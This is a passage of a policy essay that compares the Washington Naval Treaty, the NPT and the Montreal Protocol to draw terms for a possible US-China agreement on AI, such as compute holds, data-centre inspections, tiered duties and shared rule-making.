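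### Why Japan gave notice in 1934

Many Japanese officers never accepted the bargain. Vice-Admiral Kato Kanji, the delegation's chief naval expert, called it an "unequal treaty" and argued that a sovereign nation was entitled to parity. On the day Japan agreed to 60 per cent, someone saw him crying and shouting that war with America had begun. The cuts also hurt naval careers. The Naval Academy admitted less than a fifth as many students in 1922 as it had the year before.

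Kato Tomosaburo died in 1923, and his opponents gained influence. In 1924 the United States banned Japanese immigration. According to Mukherjee, the ban convinced many Japanese moderates that the West would never treat Japan as an equal.

A second treaty, signed in London in 1930, extended the limits to cruisers, destroyers and submarines. Japan obtained almost 70 per cent of American tonnage across these classes, and parity in submarines. The navy's hardliners were dissatisfied because the ratio for heavy cruisers was still nominally 60 per cent and the submarine limit was well below what their war plans required. Kato Kanji compared the offer to a pie crust without the filling. That November a gunman shot the prime minister who had approved the treaty, and the navy later forced out many of the officers who supported it.

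On 29 December 1934 Japan gave notice that it would end the Washington treaty. Its ambassador, Saito, asked for the ratio system to be replaced by a new agreement, "just, fair and adequate in conception" (*The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*). According to *Naval Treaty Denounced*, a contemporary newspaper report, he said Japan would discard half its navy if all three powers accepted a common maximum. The American secretary of state replied that countries should have equal security, which did not require equal armaments (Hull (1934), in *Statement of the Secretary of State, Mr. Cordell Hull*). His argument had some merit, because the United States and Britain had to defend more than one ocean, and equal fleets would have made Japan by far the strongest power in its own waters. But it did not address the objection of officers who regarded the ratio as a national humiliation.

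Japan also had reasons other than inequality for leaving. It had seized Manchuria in 1931, and its navy wanted a larger fleet than any likely treaty would permit. Resentment of the inequality helped the officers who wanted that fleet win public support. In 1930 Kato Kanji asked a colleague in London for more telegrams about "Anglo-American oppression", to stir up opinion at home. No party has left the NPT in protest at its inequality, but few have had what Japan had in 1934: a great-power rival, the industry to compete with it and a date on which the treaty could lawfully end.

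### Does arms control need equals?

In the debate over a possible US-China deal on AI, some writers say that arms control has worked only between equals. Mahmood (2026) says this almost as bluntly in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*. Chris McGuire, a former American official, makes a more careful claim in the Council on Foreign Relations' *How to Reach an AI Arms Control Deal With China*. He says that every treaty between two states on strategic weapons came about either when they were at overall parity or when one had concluded that it could not win.

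McGuire's best evidence in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China* is the series of American-Soviet and American-Russian treaties that set identical limits on missiles and bombers, from SALT II in 1979 to New START in 2010. His main exception is the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, under which the Soviet Union destroyed 1,846 missiles and the United States 846. Mikhail Gorbachev accepted the unequal cuts because he thought his country could no longer afford the race. McGuire concludes that the United States should first persuade China that it cannot catch up in AI. Before a summit in May 2026, he estimated that the United States was eight months ahead, and thought tighter export controls could extend the lead to eighteen or twenty-four months.

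The blunt version is wrong, because the NPT, the Washington treaty and the missile treaty of 1987 all dealt with states of unequal strength. The careful version fits the Washington treaty fairly well, since Kato Tomosaburo signed after deciding that Japan could not win. It fits Britain less well, because Britain accepted parity with the United States even though its existing fleet was 147 to the Americans' 100, by a Japanese estimate in 1914-1918-online's *Washington Conference 1921-1922* (2021). McGuire could answer that Britain was giving up a lead it expected to lose.

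The 1963 ban on above-ground nuclear tests is harder for him to explain. He includes it among the treaties between equals because both sides had already carried out many tests. But the United States then had about 28,000 nuclear warheads and the Soviet Union about 4,000. The Soviet Union was still trying to catch up. It kept testing underground, and by the late 1970s it had more warheads than the United States. A trailing state may therefore accept a limit if it still has another way to close the gap.

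"Parity" can also be defined loosely. SALT I, in 1972, froze a larger Soviet missile force but did not limit the number of warheads on each missile, where the United States was ahead, and McGuire counts this as preserving parity. If any offsetting advantages count as parity, almost every treaty that both sides were willing to sign will look like a treaty between equals. But this also means negotiators can sometimes create a balance by trading one advantage for another, as Japan did when it accepted less tonnage in return for a freeze on bases.

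States can also set a common limit above everyone's present level. In *The 700 Club*, Lewis (2026) suggests that the United States, Russia and China each pledge to deploy no more than 700 long-range missiles and heavy bombers. All three are already below that number, though their warhead stocks differ greatly. The pledge would not stop China moving towards parity, and Lewis presents it as a way to gain time for talks.

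McGuire's strategy might produce an agreement, but probably one like the 1922 treaty. A government that had decided it could not win signed that treaty, and officials who thought it still might win resented it. McGuire himself reports that Chinese military strategists already see arms control as a way for great powers to protect their advantages, and that they blame Soviet concessions for weakening the Soviet Union. He expects China to comply because it would fear getting caught, but that fear would last only as long as the American lead. The two countries would also have no agreement while the United States was trying to widen its lead.

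### When the stronger side goes first

The Montreal Protocol of 1987 places heavier duties on the stronger countries. It restricts chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which were once common in refrigerators and spray cans and destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Article 5 lets a developing country delay each restriction by ten years if it uses less than 0.3 kilograms per person of the main controlled substances. The parties later tightened the timetable, requiring rich countries to give up almost all CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010.

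India and China stayed out of the Montreal Protocol at first. They used few CFCs, but they expected hundreds of millions of people to buy refrigerators and wanted help with the cost of substitutes. In 1990 the parties decided to create a fund, financed by the rich countries, to pay the agreed extra costs of compliance. They set aside $160 million for its first three years and promised another $80 million if India and China joined. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. The amended protocol recognises that developing countries' compliance depends on this help. If a country cannot comply because the help has not come, it may take its case to the other parties, who must consider it before they can start non-compliance proceedings against that country.

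This success had other causes besides good terms. A few large companies made most CFCs, and some of them were developing substitutes that they hoped to sell worldwide. The protocol also restricts trade with non-parties, so staying out was costly. No government thought its survival depended on CFCs, whereas McGuire says that both the United States and China regard leadership in AI as "strategically existential". The case of India and China is good evidence that money and time can persuade reluctant poorer states to join, but much weaker evidence that great powers would offer such terms for AI.

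| | NPT | Washington Naval Treaty | Montreal Protocol |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dated duties for the stronger side | None | Scrap most surplus ships within 18 months | Give up almost all CFCs by 1996 |
| Duration | 25 years, then permanent | To the end of 1936, then until two years after any party gave notice | Permanent |
| What decides a state's tier | A nuclear test before 1967 | A tonnage fixed for each country | Level of development and CFC use per person |
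| What the weaker side gets | Peaceful technology, in no stated amount | A halt to its rivals' shipbuilding and Pacific bases | Ten more years and a fund |
| Who can change the rules | A majority that includes all five nuclear-weapon states | All parties together | For tighter limits, two-thirds of parties, with a majority in each tier |

### Terms for an AI agreement

A duty with a deadline lets other states measure compliance, as the CWC's deadlines did even though the United States and Russia missed them. In an AI agreement, the leading states might promise to open their largest data centres to inspectors by a certain date, or to hold their training runs at the present size for two years. If training compute would otherwise grow fivefold a year, a two-year hold would mean forgoing a 25-fold increase. A country that began with a 5,000th of the leader's compute, roughly India's position,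 and kept growing fivefold a year would still have only a 200th when the hold ended. The leaders would remain far ahead of most countries, but could lose their advantage over a close competitor that did not make the same promise.

An end date makes lower status easier to accept, as it did for West Germany and Italy under the NPT, but it also gives opponents a date to prepare for. In July 1930 Japan's Supreme Military Council told the emperor that the navy opposed continuing the London treaty after 1936. Under the Washington treaty, one party's notice ended the agreement for all five. The NPT has the opposite weakness, because its lower tier could use its leverage only once, in 1995. An AI agreement could instead require a majority in each tier to renew it every few years, and let a state leave without ending it for the rest. The leading states would have to keep earning the others' consent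 and watch for governments stockpiling chips before each vote.

Tiers based on conduct would give excluded states a way to move up. After the Biden administration sorted countries into groups for chip exports, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping the groups but treating India, Israel and Poland better. Those three countries would have benefited, but Washington would still have decided each country's group. Under a published standard of conduct, like the one in Belfield's plan for chips, any state that met the standard would qualify for better treatment. The United States could no longer grant or withdraw that treatment as a favour, and might have to admit China.

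Promised benefits are more convincing when countries can check whether they have received them. Japan could find out whether anyone was fortifying Guam, but Article IV of the NPT promises no particular amount of help. An AI agreement could guarantee the lower tier a fixed supply of computing power, located in countries that the leaders do not control, and suspend that tier's duties if the supply stopped. At $30,000 each, 100,000 advanced chips would cost $3 billion, before buildings and electricity, and would need replacing within a few years. That would be more expensive than the ozone fund, which has received more than $4 billion since 1991. The United States might object less to the expense than to losing the power to cut other countries off, which it used in June 2026.

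A share in decisions protects the other terms, because whoever controls the rules can later take back what they gave. The Montreal Protocol originally let parties tighten its limits only if those in favour accounted for at least half of all consumption, which gave the heaviest users great influence. In 1990 the parties replaced this test with a majority in each tier, and gave each tier seven seats on the fund's committee. An AI treaty would need such decisions often. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) reviews proposals to reconsider compute thresholds every year or even every couple of months. Requiring both tiers to agree would protect the leaders from being outvoted, but it would also prevent them from acting quickly alone when a new model proved dangerous. They might keep a power to impose emergency limits that expired after, say, 90 days unless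 both tiers approved them.
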